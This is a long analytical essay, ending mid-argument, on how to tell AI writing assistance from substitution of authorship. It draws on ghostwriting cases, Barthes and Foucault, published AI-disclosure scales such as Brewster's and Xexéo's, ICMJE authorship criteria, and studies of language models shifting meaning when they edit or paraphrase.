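# Where AI assistance ends and substitution of authorship begins

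## What does it mean to be the author of a text?

An author is the person who gets the credit for a text and answers for it. Few authors work entirely alone. Editors cut their drafts, colleagues suggest arguments, and some famous people hire a professional to write the whole book. AI systems now offer almost anyone all these kinds of help, from fixing a comma to supplying the idea, the argument and the finished pages. Teachers, journal editors, publishers and courts therefore have to decide how much help a person can take and still count as the author. Help is *assistance* if the credited person is still the author by the standard that applies to the work. It is *substitution* if it does the part of the work that makes people regard that person as the author.

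A student who pastes a draft into an AI assistant and types "make this essay better" may want her spelling corrected, or she may want a new essay on the same topic, with a thesis she had not thought of. Correcting her spelling is a kind of *transformation*, which means changing text the user supplied, whether by correcting, translating, paraphrasing or condensing it. Writing the new essay is *generation*, which means producing text or ideas the user did not supply. A heavy rewrite can start as transformation and become generation within a paragraph.

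Human proofreaders have the same problem. Harwood (2018), in *What do proofreaders of student writing do to a master’s essay?*, gave 14 proofreaders at UK universities the same weak essay by a student writing in a second language, and had them explain their changes aloud as they worked. They treated it very differently. Similar research has found that some proofreaders keep to grammar and syntax while others intervene in the argument. In a South African survey, proofreaders broadly agreed that most copyediting of student work was acceptable and that most changes to structure and content were not. They disagreed most about rewriting passages to improve the style, and what our student typed could fairly be read as a request for that.

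### What readers use a name for

Readers and institutions use an author's name for at least four purposes: to give credit, to assign responsibility, to judge the person's abilities, and to settle who holds the legal rights. When one person thinks up, writes and publishes a text, all four apply to her, and nobody needs to separate them. In other cases they don't all apply to the same person, and this was true long before AI.

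The person credited with a text may not have written it. Bryant recounts in *Prince Harry’s ghostwriter is so interesting Clooney made a film* that the journalist J.R. Moehringer ghostwrote *Open*, the tennis player Andre Agassi's 2009 memoir. Agassi offered him a co-author credit, but Moehringer declined. Price retells in *Authorship Has Outgrown Its Vocabulary* how Moehringer later found himself yelling at the television while Agassi accepted praise for the book on a talk show. Agassi got the credit, but anyone who took the praise as evidence that he could write like that was mistaken.

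A named author can also shift responsibility for a text to someone else. Kristi Noem, the former US Secretary of Homeland Security, blamed her ghostwriter when her memoir wrongly described her meeting North Korea's dictator. According to an essay from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college, ghostwriters often take the blame like this. Their contracts include a warranty that they have checked for factual errors and plagiarism. That may settle responsibility between the ghostwriter and the named author, but Noem's readers signed no such contract and have only her name to go on.

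In mathematics, being named as a paper's author is becoming weaker evidence of ability, even though a mathematician can still answer for every line of her paper. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, report that language models can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. They propose that hiring committees and graduate programmes rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and stop treating papers alone as decisive.

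In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) would subtract from a paper's human merit whatever standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Under that rule, someone who works out a routine proof unaided shows real skill but earns no credit for it.

A commenter on *Academic ghostwriting* (2010), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, points out that the nominal author of a ghostwritten piece has to take responsibility for it, but the text may still legally belong to someone else. A professor could agree with every sentence published under her name and have no right to publish it. Copyright law has separate tests for whether anyone owns a text that an AI system wrote.

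### The help people accepted before AI

Most of what an AI assistant does to a text was already some person's job. A secretary taking dictation supplies none of the wording, only the typing and perhaps the layout. An editor supplies some wording and suggests many deletions, all of which the writer can refuse. A speechwriter may write the whole speech, but the politician who delivers it bears the consequences. Some ghostwriters originate most of the ideas and words, others find better language for what the client already thinks, and many fall somewhere in between.

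We cannot tell whether a helper has displaced the author just from the share of words the helper supplied. A novel's translator, for example, chooses every word that her readers see, but the novelist is still its author. We credit the translator separately, for a different job.

People still use that kind of arithmetic. In October 2026 the Danish entrepreneur Martin Thorborg explained on television that he had made his autobiography by dictating 25 to 30 hours of recordings, which an AI system transcribed and divided into chapters. He said that writing the book himself would have taken ten to twenty times as long. *Thorborg amok på minister* (Panduro, 2026), in the newspaper B.T., reports that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told him he had written only a twentieth of it. Thorborg replied that the system had learned from his own material, including thousands of emails and five earlier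 books.

Stampe seems to have taken her fraction from Thorborg's estimate of the time he saved. That is a poor measure of authorship, because a typist can save a slow writer a great deal of time without becoming an author. Authorship depends on which jobs the system did. If it transcribed the tapes and cut them into chapters, it did the work of a secretary and an editor. If it also composed the sentences, it did the work of a ghostwriter, and training it on Thorborg's emails would have helped it imitate his voice. Even then, the life and the stories came from him.

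### Why a memoir may have a ghost and an exam may not

Ghostwritten memoirs have long caused little scandal, but a student who hands in a ghostwritten essay is cheating, even though the help may be identical. Plagiarism Today's *Why is Ghostwriting not Always Considered Plagiarism?* attributes the difference to what the audience expects and how much the work depends on the integrity of its authorship. It also notes that lawyers copy large amounts of text into their motions without citation, and nobody objects because nobody reads a motion to judge the lawyer's originality.

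An author's name entitles the audience to infer different things from different texts. A reader of *Open* may infer that the events happened to Agassi and that he stands by the account, but not that he chose the wording. An examiner infers from the name on an essay that the student has the abilities shown in it. Exams exist to support that inference, which is false if a ghostwriter wrote the essay.

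The word "entitled" matters here, because many people probably do believe that celebrities write their own books. The Office of Research Integrity, a US government body, is stricter than the publishing trade. In its guidance on plagiarism, it says that an unacknowledged ghostwriter misleads readers into taking the celebrity for the sole author, and it allows only that speechwriters may be an exception. Price answers that everyone in publishing knows how such books get made and that no one calls Agassi a fraud. But readers don't necessarily know what publishers know, so the memoir is a weaker precedent than Price suggests. I suspect the practice survives because the mistake has so few consequences.

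A reader who learns that J.R. Moehringer ghostwrote Andre Agassi's memoir can no longer credit Agassi with the prose, though the book still tells his story. But an employer who learns that a graduate bought her thesis has lost a reason for hiring her.

Readers infer independence as well as skill from an author's name. The Office of Research Integrity describes a typical case from medicine, in which a drug company hires an outside expert to write a "balanced" review of its product and hands over a draft by its own ghostwriter. The expert may be capable of writing the review and may agree with all of it, but readers still mistake the company's judgement for an independent one. Professional medical writers also help researchers prepare manuscripts, but their code of ethics requires the publication to disclose their involvement and who paid for it.

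With AI, the equivalent step is *disclosure*, a statement to readers, editors or examiners of how the writer used AI. Disclosure can correct a false inference, but it can also make the writer look less capable. The Office of Research Integrity gives the example of a doctoral candidate who relies heavily on an editing service. This may be acceptable if the candidate acknowledges the full extent of the help, but candidates often do not, because acknowledging it suggests that they lack skills a doctoral student should have.

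What readers can reasonably infer from an author's name alone can also change. In *What Is Authorship When Machines Can Write?*, the historian McCray writes that a few years ago it would have seemed bizarre to have to state that he wrote every word of his new book. Readers once took that for granted of a historian, but they no longer can if enough historians use AI to draft.

### Barthes and Foucault

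Some defenders of AI-assisted writing reply that the solitary author was always a myth, citing two French essays from the late 1960s. *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) uses both essays against Stampe and concludes that the author is the person who can answer for the text.

In *The Death of the Author*, Barthes attacked literary critics' habit of explaining works by their makers' lives, such as Baudelaire's poetry by his failure as a man and Van Gogh's painting by his madness. He held that the author is a modern figure, which society produced as it discovered the prestige of the individual at the end of the Middle Ages. He described a text as "a tissue of citations" from countless sources and argued that a writer can only combine kinds of writing that already exist. In his view, the reader gives the text whatever unity it has, and assigning it an author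 limits it to a single, final meaning.

Barthes's view that all phrases come from elsewhere weakens one argument against AI help, that a text cannot be yours if its phrases came from elsewhere. But an examiner who agrees with Barthes can still fail a student who bought her essay, because Barthes was asking where the meaning of a text lies, and the examiner wants to know what the student can do.

Foucault (1969) argued in *What is an Author?* that an author's name groups texts together and governs how people receive them. He observed that a private letter has a signatory and an anonymous poster has a writer, but neither has an author. He also argued that societies began to assign books to real authors when they wanted someone to punish for transgressive writing, and that strict copyright rules followed only around the end of the eighteenth century.

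The kinds of text that need a named author have also changed over time. On Foucault's account, medieval readers accepted stories and epics without asking who wrote them, but accepted scientific texts as true only if they carried a name such as Hippocrates or Pliny. By the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, readers accepted scientific texts on their merits and required an author's name for literature. This history makes it hard to insist that "author" has one natural meaning that AI has violated, and it makes different rules for memoirs and exams seem fairly ordinary.

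Foucault described how societies came to want a person who could answer for a text. He did not recommend answerability as the test of authorship, and near the end of his essay he imagined a culture with no need for authors. Barthes did not propose an answerable person either. Bjerre may be right that answering for a text is what makes someone its author, but Foucault and Barthes don't establish this, so the view needs its own defence.

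### Four criteria and the rules that bind a writer

Current disputes draw on four criteria for telling assistance from substitution:

- *Contribution* is what a person or system supplied to the work, in ideas, structure, wording or checking.
- *Accountability* is being able and obliged to explain the work, correct it and bear its consequences.
- *Intent* is what the user aims at in using the help, including what she wants readers to believe about who did the work.
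- *Provenance* is the record or evidence of where the words and ideas came from.

Stampe judged by contribution when she gave Thorborg his twentieth, and Guo does the same when he subtracts what a machine could have done. Bjerre and Price put accountability first. So do the medical journals, which have formal authorship criteria. Pennock (2026) does too, arguing in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI systems cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. Intent separates the student who wants her commas fixed from the one who wants her teacher to admire an argument she didn't make.

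Provenance is easiest to establish when drafts or recordings survive, as Thorborg's tapes might. Otherwise people have to judge from the text itself. Foucault recounts how Saint Jerome did this with Christian writings, rejecting works that were inferior to the supposed author's other works, contradicted their doctrine, differed from them in style or mentioned events after the author's death. An *AI detector*, software that estimates from a text alone whether AI wrote it, loosely resembles Jerome's test of style.

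What a particular writer may do on a particular day depends not on any of the four but on the *binding norms* that apply to her, meaning rules she is under because of a role or an agreement, such as a course rule or a journal policy. The University of Southern California forbids its members to present content by others, including generative AI, as their own. A retired tennis player working on his memoirs is under no such rule, though his publisher's contract may contain a different one.

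The student who typed "make this essay better" may or may not know her course's rule, but the assistant has only her draft and those four words. A *developer*, meaning a business that builds a product on an AI model and gives the model standing instructions, can sometimes supply the missing context, for instance by stating that everyone using its tutoring service is at school. A general-purpose chatbot may have no such instruction, and the same request could come from a student or a columnist.

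## What kinds of help lie between spell-check and a finished text?

An assistant that receives a draft and the words "make this essay better" could do any of a dozen jobs. In each of them the user brings something and the system adds the rest:

| Job | The user supplies | The system supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | every word | standard spellings |
| Correcting grammar | every sentence | agreement, tense, punctuation |
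| Rewording a sentence | the sentence and its meaning | another way of putting it |
| Paraphrasing a passage | the claims and their order | nearly all the wording |
| Translating | a complete text in another language | every word the reader sees |
| Condensing | a longer text | the choice of what to leave out, and often new wording |
| Restructuring | the claims, and perhaps most of the sentences | their order and emphasis |
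| Giving feedback | a draft | judgements about it, and sometimes a new argument |
| Outlining | a topic, perhaps a thesis | the sequence of points, and often some of the points |
| Suggesting ideas | a topic or a question | claims, examples or a thesis |
| Drafting from notes | facts, opinions, recordings | the sentences, and usually their order |
| Drafting from a bare prompt | a topic | everything else |

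The first seven jobs are transformation, while outlining, suggesting ideas and drafting are mostly generation. Feedback fits neither category well. It does not edit the text, but a comment such as "your real argument is in the third paragraph" can change an essay more than a rewrite would.

United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that two-thirds of ChatGPT writing tasks involve editing, critiquing or translating the user's own text. But that figure counts what users request, and a requested edit can change the text so much that it becomes a different essay.

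### A student's paragraph

Suppose our student's essay is about free buses, and this is her rough paragraph, 60 words long:

> My town made the buses free last year and I think it was mostly a mistake. My bus to school is fuller now but it still come once a hour, so some people who drove before still drives. Free is nice and all, but you cant take a bus that dont come. They should of payed for more buses instead.

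She gives a verdict, reports two things she has seen, infers that some drivers have kept their habits, and recommends a better use of the money. She limits her claims by saying that the policy was *mostly* a mistake and that *some* people still drive.

A spelling and grammar check changes seven words and adds two commas:

> My town made the buses free last year, and I think it was mostly a mistake. My bus to school is fuller now, but it still comes once an hour, so some people who drove before still drive. Free is nice and all, but you can't take a bus that doesn't come. They should have paid for more buses instead.

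All her claims survive, and so do 53 of her 60 words.

A language model won't necessarily stop there, even if she tells it to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The instructions ranged from fixing the grammar to expanding the text. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for the cars. The grammar edit reversed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut the essays' pronouns by 31 to 56%, part of a general shift from first-person remarks to impersonal ones.

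The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, including some on its claims and evidence, so changing the content did not always go against their instructions. But the comments don't account for the drift, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that they helped limit it. A more important caveat is that these were small models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stronger ones may follow a grammar instruction more closely.

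Now suppose the student asks for a paraphrase and gets this:

> Last year my town made its buses free, and I think that was a mistake. My school bus is more crowded but still runs only once an hour, so people who used to drive still do. A free bus is of little use if it rarely comes, so the money would have been better spent on more buses.

The paragraph no longer contains any three consecutive words from the student's version. Her claims have changed too, though this is easy to miss without a close comparison. Without "mostly" and "some", the paragraph reads as an outright condemnation of the policy and suggests that nobody gave up driving. A bus that comes every hour now "rarely arrives". Her "bus to school", an ordinary town bus, has become a "school bus", which in many places never charged a fare. If a teacher objects that the paragraph exaggerates, the student will have to defend claims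 she didn't make.

She might ask another chatbot to check that the meaning is the same, but *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) gives her some reason not to trust the answer. Kaliutau planted one small change in each of 80 passages, such as turning "roughly 1.5 percent water" into "exactly 1.5 percent water", and asked four language models whether the altered passage preserved the meaning of the original. The same models judged again after everything around the altered sentence had been reworded, with the original to compare both times. Rewording the surroundings raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected a change from "often" to "always" when nothing else in the passage had changed, but called the same change "minor" and approved it when the rest had been reworded.

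Giving the models a short checklist that included qualifications and frequency words cut the wrong approvals to at most one passage for three of the four models. So the student would do better to ask about words like "mostly" and "some" than to ask whether the meaning is the same.

Because Kaliutau planted the errors, the main experiment shows how well models check a paraphrase but gives little evidence of how often a paraphrase goes wrong. More worryingly, 20 of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau reviewed showed a possible shift in meaning beyond the planted errors, even though the model that did the rewording was told to keep every claim and qualification.

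Translating and condensing carry similar risks. A translator has to replace every word, and the new language may force a choice that the original left open. Condensing a text means dropping something, and qualifying words are the easiest to drop. Cut to ten words, the student's paragraph might become "Free buses were a mistake; the town needed more buses."

Restructuring can leave the words alone and still change the argument. Here is the corrected paragraph in a new order:

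> My town made the buses free last year. That's nice, and my bus to school is fuller now. But it still comes only once an hour, so some people who drove before still drive. I think making the buses free was mostly a mistake. They should have paid for more buses instead.

This version changes one "but" to "and" and takes its other 59 words from the corrected version, in a different order. The student gave her verdict first and then her reasons, but here the reasons lead to the verdict. Her draft also left it unclear whether the fuller bus was a success or a nuisance. The new order puts it next to "free is nice and all", which makes it a point in the policy's favour. She may have meant that, or she may have been complaining that she has to stand.

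*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), a paper on AI detectors, puts its main dividing line at about this point. It sorts texts into four classes: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI-generated. Involvement is low if the AI changes only word choice and the form of individual sentences, and high once it takes over the organisation of the text. The reordered paragraph therefore counts as high involvement even though it keeps nearly all the student's words, while a faithful paraphrase that keeps hardly any of her phrases counts as low.

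Finally, she abandons her draft, opens a new chat and asks for 60 words on whether towns should make buses free:

> Free public transport can make towns fairer and greener and help their economies. Removing fares helps low-income residents reach jobs, schools and hospitals, and encourages drivers to leave their cars at home. But towns must also plan carefully and invest in frequent, reliable services if they want lasting change.

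Only the topic is hers. The new text doesn't mention her town or her bus, and its verdict is the opposite of hers. It does include one of her points, that free travel is not much use without frequent buses, but that can't have come from her, because the new chat did not contain her draft. The point is just a common one about free buses. A teacher who had read the rough paragraph might well give her credit for it.

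### The published scales

Several people have tried to divide this range into numbered levels. Brewster (2026), in *Stop asking writers if they used AI. Just ask them how much*, did so after the investor Stanley Druckenmiller admitted using AI for an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal*. The AI detector Pangram scored the piece as 100% AI. Druckenmiller said that he had rejected many of the chatbot's suggestions and that it had not written the whole thing. Brewster, a journalist who runs a publishing platform, wants writers to print one of six labels with their bylines:

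- H5: no AI, apart from spell-check.
- H4: AI helped with research, fact-checking, headline ideas or grammar, but never rewrote a sentence.
- H3: the author wrote the full draft, and AI rewrote, condensed or reordered parts of it.
- H2: author and AI went back and forth, but the argument is the author's, who also did a real edit.
- H1: AI wrote the first full draft from the author's notes, interviews or reporting.
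- H0: AI wrote the piece from a prompt alone, with light edits at most.

An earlier scale, Plagiarism Today's *The Gradient of AI Usage* (2024), has ten steps. They run from writing with no automated help, through AI rewriting of sentences (step 3) and paragraphs (step 4), to AI-generated text that people edited heavily (step 8), lightly (step 9) or not at all (step 10). Plagiarism Today expected few objections to the first three steps. It considered AI to shift from editor to co-author around steps 4 and 5, and to be the primary author from step 6.

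*Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from STM, a trade association of scientific publishers, sorts AI use into nine categories rather than ranking it by degree. Three concern the text of a paper: refining its language, writing or drafting it, and translating it. The other six cover uses involving images, code and references, among others, and the last is passing off AI-generated content as real research data. Schoenenberger, McNeice and van Rossum, who worked on the list, stress in *Classifying AI Use in Manuscript Preparation* (2025) that the list does not recommend what publishers should allow. Publishers are supposed to use its vocabulary to write their own rules.

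The schemes treat the same job quite differently:

| Job | Brewster | Plagiarism Today | STM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | H4 | step 2 | refining language |
| Rewording a sentence | H3 | step 3 | refining language |
| Paraphrasing a whole paragraph | H3 | step 4 | drafting, if the rewrite is significant |
| Reordering the argument | H3 | no step | no clear place |
| Translating | no level | no step | its own activity |
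| Drafting from the author's notes | H1 | steps 8 to 10 | drafting |
| Drafting from a bare prompt | H0 | steps 8 to 10 | drafting |
| Suggesting the thesis | H4, if the author writes the prose | left out | no activity |

Brewster draws his first important line between fixing a sentence's grammar and rewriting it, so a single reworded sentence moves a writer from H4 to H3. Plagiarism Today treats rewording a sentence as ordinary help and starts to raise concerns when whole paragraphs change. STM draws the line where AI "significantly" rewrites a text, but doesn't define the word. Two editors could disagree about whether it applies to the student's paraphrase.

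On Brewster's scale, the student's corrected paragraph is H4 and the one from the bare prompt is H0, which seems right. The paraphrase and the reordered version are both H3, although the paraphrase lost her wording and some of her meaning, while the reordered version kept nearly every word.

The two scales also measure different things near the bottom. Brewster separates H1 from H0 by where the ideas came from, while Plagiarism Today separates its last three steps by how much a person edited the result. So a writer who gives a chatbot ten pages of notes and publishes its draft untouched is at H1 for Brewster, one level from the end, but at the last step of Plagiarism Today's older scale. Someone who types a one-line prompt and spends a day reworking the result is at step 8 on that scale. Brewster has no obvious level for that person, since H0 allows only light edits and H2 requires the argument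 to be the author's.

A more practical problem with H0 is that Brewster calls it "A.I. Slop". His label depends on writers reporting honestly on themselves, and few will print that phrase next to their own names. He acknowledges that such scales are still rare, though he found one publisher, The Datatech Times, that prints an AI level beside every byline.

### Ideas without words, and words without ideas

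All these scales assume that help increases along a single dimension. Suppose the assistant leaves the student's paragraph alone and asks her whether extra buses would have cost the town more than free ones. She hadn't thought about cost. She spends the rest of the essay on it, works out her own answer and types every sentence herself. The assistant supplied the essay's central idea but none of its words. Brewster's scale rates this as H4, the same as a grammar check.

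Plagiarism Today left ideas out of its gradient deliberately, on the grounds that brainstorming with an AI is not much different from searching the internet or asking a person. That may be a sensible view of blogging. In a philosophy seminar, where the argument is most of what a student gets marks for, the omission would hide the help that matters most. (What suggestions of this kind do to a writer's own opinions is a separate matter.)

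*The ghost in the machine* is an editor's letter published in *Scientific American* in March 2026. The editor talked through the points aloud, and an AI system transcribed the speech and assembled it into a letter. The letter includes the line "It provided the form; I provided the soul," which the editor approved but may not have written.

That is nearly accurate. After the first draft, the system offered to add some data about AI's growth in research, and the editor agreed. The letter cites a Wiley study in which AI adoption among researchers rose from 57% to 84% in a year. The editor then told the system to write the paragraph explaining where those figures came from. So the system supplied much of the wording, one piece of evidence and the account of its own contribution. The letter also describes AI tools as "improving at a logarithmic pace", which would mean that their progress is slowing,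 presumably the opposite of what the editor meant. Readers can't tell from the printed letter whether the error arose in the dictation or in the assembly.

On Brewster's scale, the letter is H3 if the dictation counts as a full draft and H1 if it counts as notes. Either way, the editor ranks below the student who borrowed her essay's central idea. Yet the editor knew what the letter would argue before the system wrote any of it, while the student found her argument only when the assistant asked about cost.

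Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, begin with one student who types every word of an essay whose thesis came from an AI, and another who dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the AI as a typist. To measure these contributions separately, they had language models break 638 real conversations into small requirements, such as including a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. They then traced who had introduced each requirement and who had carried it out.

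People did 75 to 89% of the goal-setting, and the AI systems did 96 to 99% of the work of carrying the goals out. Most of the conversations therefore look more like the editor's than the student's. But the systems' share of goal-setting rose as the goals became more specific, and some of their influence was indirect. In a small sample of requirements that users had introduced under the AI's influence, about 60% came after the user reacted to something the AI had produced. The student's new interest in cost is a similar case. The method is limited for essays because it adds up requirements, and the thesis may be just one of them.

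The percentage of a text that AI has touched is a poor guide to how much of the authorship it has taken over. A spell-checker, as the online essay *Where AI assistance ends and the writer begins* points out, goes over every word without taking anything from the writer. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, considered a numerical threshold for research papers but rejected it because there is no clear way to calculate what proportion of a paper's results AI influenced.

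Weaver, Seghers and colleagues (2026), in *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*, present a draft with 18 categories of task instead of a scale. Idea generation and hypothesis development come first and fill the largest gap in the STM list. Drafting, translation and editing each have their own category. Weaver and colleagues note that AI language editing may be substantial help in philosophy but routine in other fields, so even a complete list of tasks would not give a ranking that holds across disciplines. They scheduled the last round of consultation on the draft for late 2026 to early 2027.

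### Xexéo's six facets

Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, keeps numbered levels but gives each text several ratings, which he calls facets. Form, Generation and Evaluation make up his core model, and Intent, Control and Traceability extend it:

| Facet | What it records | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Form | changes to a text that already exists | F0 none; F1 spelling; F2 grammar; F3 local style; F4 overall structure |
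| Generation | how the text came into being | G0 a person wrote it; G1 autocomplete; G2 simple prompt; G3 detailed prompt; G4 long conversation; G5 multi-step pipeline |
| Evaluation | who checked the result | E0 nobody; E1 software only; E2 a person, in part; E3 a person, in full; E4 several stages or independent reviewers |
| Intent | what the writer used AI for | I0 nothing, or unspecified; I1 correction; I2 transforming existing text; I3 new text; I4 ideas, framing or argument |
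| Control | who directed the process | C0 the person; C1 the person, with AI doing narrow tasks; C2 the person, guiding the AI; C3 mostly the AI, with human approval; C4 a largely automatic pipeline |
| Traceability | whether anyone could reconstruct the process | T0 no record; T1 informal notes; T2 prompts or excerpts; T3 full logs and drafts; T4 independently verifiable records |

Xexéo's "Intent" is narrower than the intent that is one of the four criteria for authorship, because it covers the job the writer wanted done but not what she wanted her readers to believe.

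Suppose the student read her last two versions in full before choosing between them, and kept her prompts. The reordered paragraph would be F4, G0, E3, I2, C1, T2. She wrote it and gave the AI the single narrow task of reorganising it. The paragraph from the bare prompt would be F0, G2, E3, I4, C3, T2. The AI supplied both the argument and the sentences from a short prompt, and nobody revised them.

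Some of those codes are debatable. Xexéo explains G0 as text produced without generative AI, which is not quite true of the reordered paragraph. But he also says that a text can be AI-edited and still human-authored, and none of his other Generation levels fits. The second paragraph could be I3 if we treat the student as having asked only for prose. Still, the codes distinguish reworking her text from replacing her ideas, which a single line does not.

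The scores don't measure how much AI was used, so adding them up would be a mistake. The student's own paragraph scores higher for Form because there was a text of hers to reorganise. A writer who argues with a chatbot for fifty turns gets G4, while one who accepts the answer to a one-line prompt gets G2, although the first writer probably contributed far more. Higher scores for Evaluation and Traceability mean more checking and better records.

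The facets also describe what people and systems did, not how the meaning changed. The student's paraphrase would probably be coded F3, a local improvement in style, which wouldn't show that it dropped "mostly" and "some".

Xexéo warns that authors may be unable to tell neighbouring levels apart, which would make the model look more rigorous than it is. His own article, which he produced in a long conversation with an AI system and codes as an example, supports this concern. He gives its Traceability as T2 in one place and T3 in another. He also rates its Evaluation as E3, which he defines as a person's review of the entire text, but he bases that rating on having reviewed its conceptual structure and main claims. He calls for tests of whether different people would give the same text the same codes.

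Xexéo thinks the three core facets may be enough for a short classroom essay. But the origin of the ideas falls under Intent, which is not one of them. Although the student took her central idea from the assistant's question about cost, she wrote every sentence herself and reread the result, so she would get F0, G0, E3, the same code as a classmate who had never used a chatbot.

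## Can taking responsibility make up for contributing little?

A student who got her essay's central idea from a chatbot can still explain the idea, correct it and take the blame if it is wrong. A researcher can do the same for a paper that a language model drafted from her notes. If taking responsibility for a text is enough to make someone its author, it hardly matters how much of the work the AI did. Scientific journals have had to take a position on this because a wrong paper can do harm and they need someone to be responsible for it.

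### The journal editors' conditions

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, or ICMJE. To count as an author under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, a researcher has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. "Substantial contributions to the conception or design of the work", or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. "Drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content".
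3. Approving the finished paper before the journal publishes it.
4. "Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work", which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Researchers should list everyone who meets all four conditions as an author and thank other contributors in the acknowledgements. Raising money, supervising a research group in a general way, and editing or proofreading the text are not enough on their own to make someone an author. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January and kept these conditions.

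So a person who contributed nothing cannot become an author by accepting responsibility. But ICMJE doesn't define a "substantial" contribution, and its second condition has become easier to meet without writing anything. The 2019 version required anyone who had not drafted the paper to *revise* it critically, whereas the current one requires them to *review* it, which they can do without changing a word.

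ICMJE excludes chatbots because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose position most publishers follow, gives much the same reason. COPE (2023) adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement and reprints it in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

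A group of bioethics editors concede in their *Editors’ Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies* that an AI system can perhaps explain how it produced an article. But they hold that it lacks moral responsibility, which only persons can have. They admit that this may look like settling the question by stipulation.

These reasons explain why the AI is not an author, but they don't settle whether the person who prompted it, checked the output and signed the result is one. COPE holds "authors who use AI tools" fully responsible for their manuscripts, including any parts the tool produced, but this wording already assumes that these people are authors. Pennock lists three duties of scientists who use AI research agents: to supervise the agents carefully, to disclose what the agents contributed, and to answer questions from other scientists and the public. Someone could do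 all three for a paper in which the agent had done all the research.

In the title of the University of Calgary's student guide, *AI Is not an Author. You Are* (2025), the second sentence likewise doesn't follow from the first. If a student only typed the request, her essay might have no author in ICMJE's sense. But Calgary also tells students never to use AI to replace their own thinking, so it asks more of them than a willingness to answer for the text.

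Some journals also publish a list of who did what, usually using the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT). It has 14 roles: conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition.

With CRediT, a team can report that one person had the idea and another wrote the draft, but CRediT sets no minimum for authorship. Raising money is one of its roles, although ICMJE does not accept that alone as enough. ICMJE acknowledges that policies of this kind leave open "the quantity and quality of contribution that qualify an individual for authorship". If a model wrote the original draft, no person should be listed for that role.

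### Professor Smith and Professor Jones

*Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone who directs an AI system, checks its work and vouches for the result can be an author without writing a word. It compares two imaginary professors. Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, the basic idea for a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. Charlie writes the paper and revises it in response to her criticism. Smith then checks the argument and the references, and adds her name as senior author. Jones does the same with a language model, also called Charlie, but submits the paper under her name alone, with a statement of how she used AI.

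Smith meets ICMJE's conditions because she contributed to the conception of the paper, reviewed it critically, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for it. Jones did the same things, so if Smith is an author, Jones must be one too. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that journals should either accept Jones as an author or revise their criteria, and that if they revise them, many senior researchers would probably lose authorship of joint papers.

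Smith wrote nothing, but that should not by itself disqualify her as an author. Hurshman and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccine modelling with more than 15,000 co-authors. A rule that every author must write something would hide the work of the thousands who collected and interpreted data. Smith, however, collected no data either. She contributed an idea and some criticism, and in a theoretical paper much of the difficulty lies in turning a rough structure into a sound argument. Whether her share was "substantial" depends on how good the idea was and how rough the structure was.

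Readers also learn different things from the two bylines. Smith's readers see Charlie's name before hers and can credit him with the drafting, while Jones's readers see only Jones. Hurshman and colleagues note that, for the same work, Smith is the last author and Jones is the first, last and only one. They consider this a practical reason to list the model as an author, though they don't commit to any policy. Their comparison is a good argument that Jones is *an* author of her paper, but a weaker one that she should be the only author listed.

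Bylines like hers may be getting more common. *Return of the solo author* (2026) reports a return to single-author papers, if anything strongest among the researchers least used to publishing alone. If language models now do what co-authors did, a single name no longer means that one person did the work, and junior researchers lose the jobs on which they learned to write and analyse. Hurshman and colleagues share the worry about junior researchers, but they treat it as a reason to discourage papers like Jones's, not to deny that she is an author. That seems right, since Charlie's lost apprenticeship doesn't change what Jones did for the paper.

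Jones probably has more checking to do than Smith, because the human Charlie can answer for his own mistakes, while only Jones can answer for the model's. Hurshman and colleagues infer that a careful Jones may even be more of an author than Smith. However, Jones earns less credit for checking as models improve. Hurshman and colleagues cite a 2023 study, which they call somewhat outdated, in which ChatGPT got only 7% of its references right when writing medical papers. If the model's references are all correct, Jones adds little by checking them, although she is still just as responsible for them.

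Film directors often operate no camera and write no dialogue, and we still think of the film as theirs, but the credits name the people who did those jobs. This weakens the comparison between Jones and a director, which might otherwise seem a better one.

### Answering for someone else's words

*The author as reporter of research advancing AI output* (Ryan, 2026) takes the stricter view that a scholar who simply submits an AI-generated text under her own name makes a false or at least very misleading claim, because she did not do the research. On this view, disclosing the source doesn't help, because she still didn't do the research.

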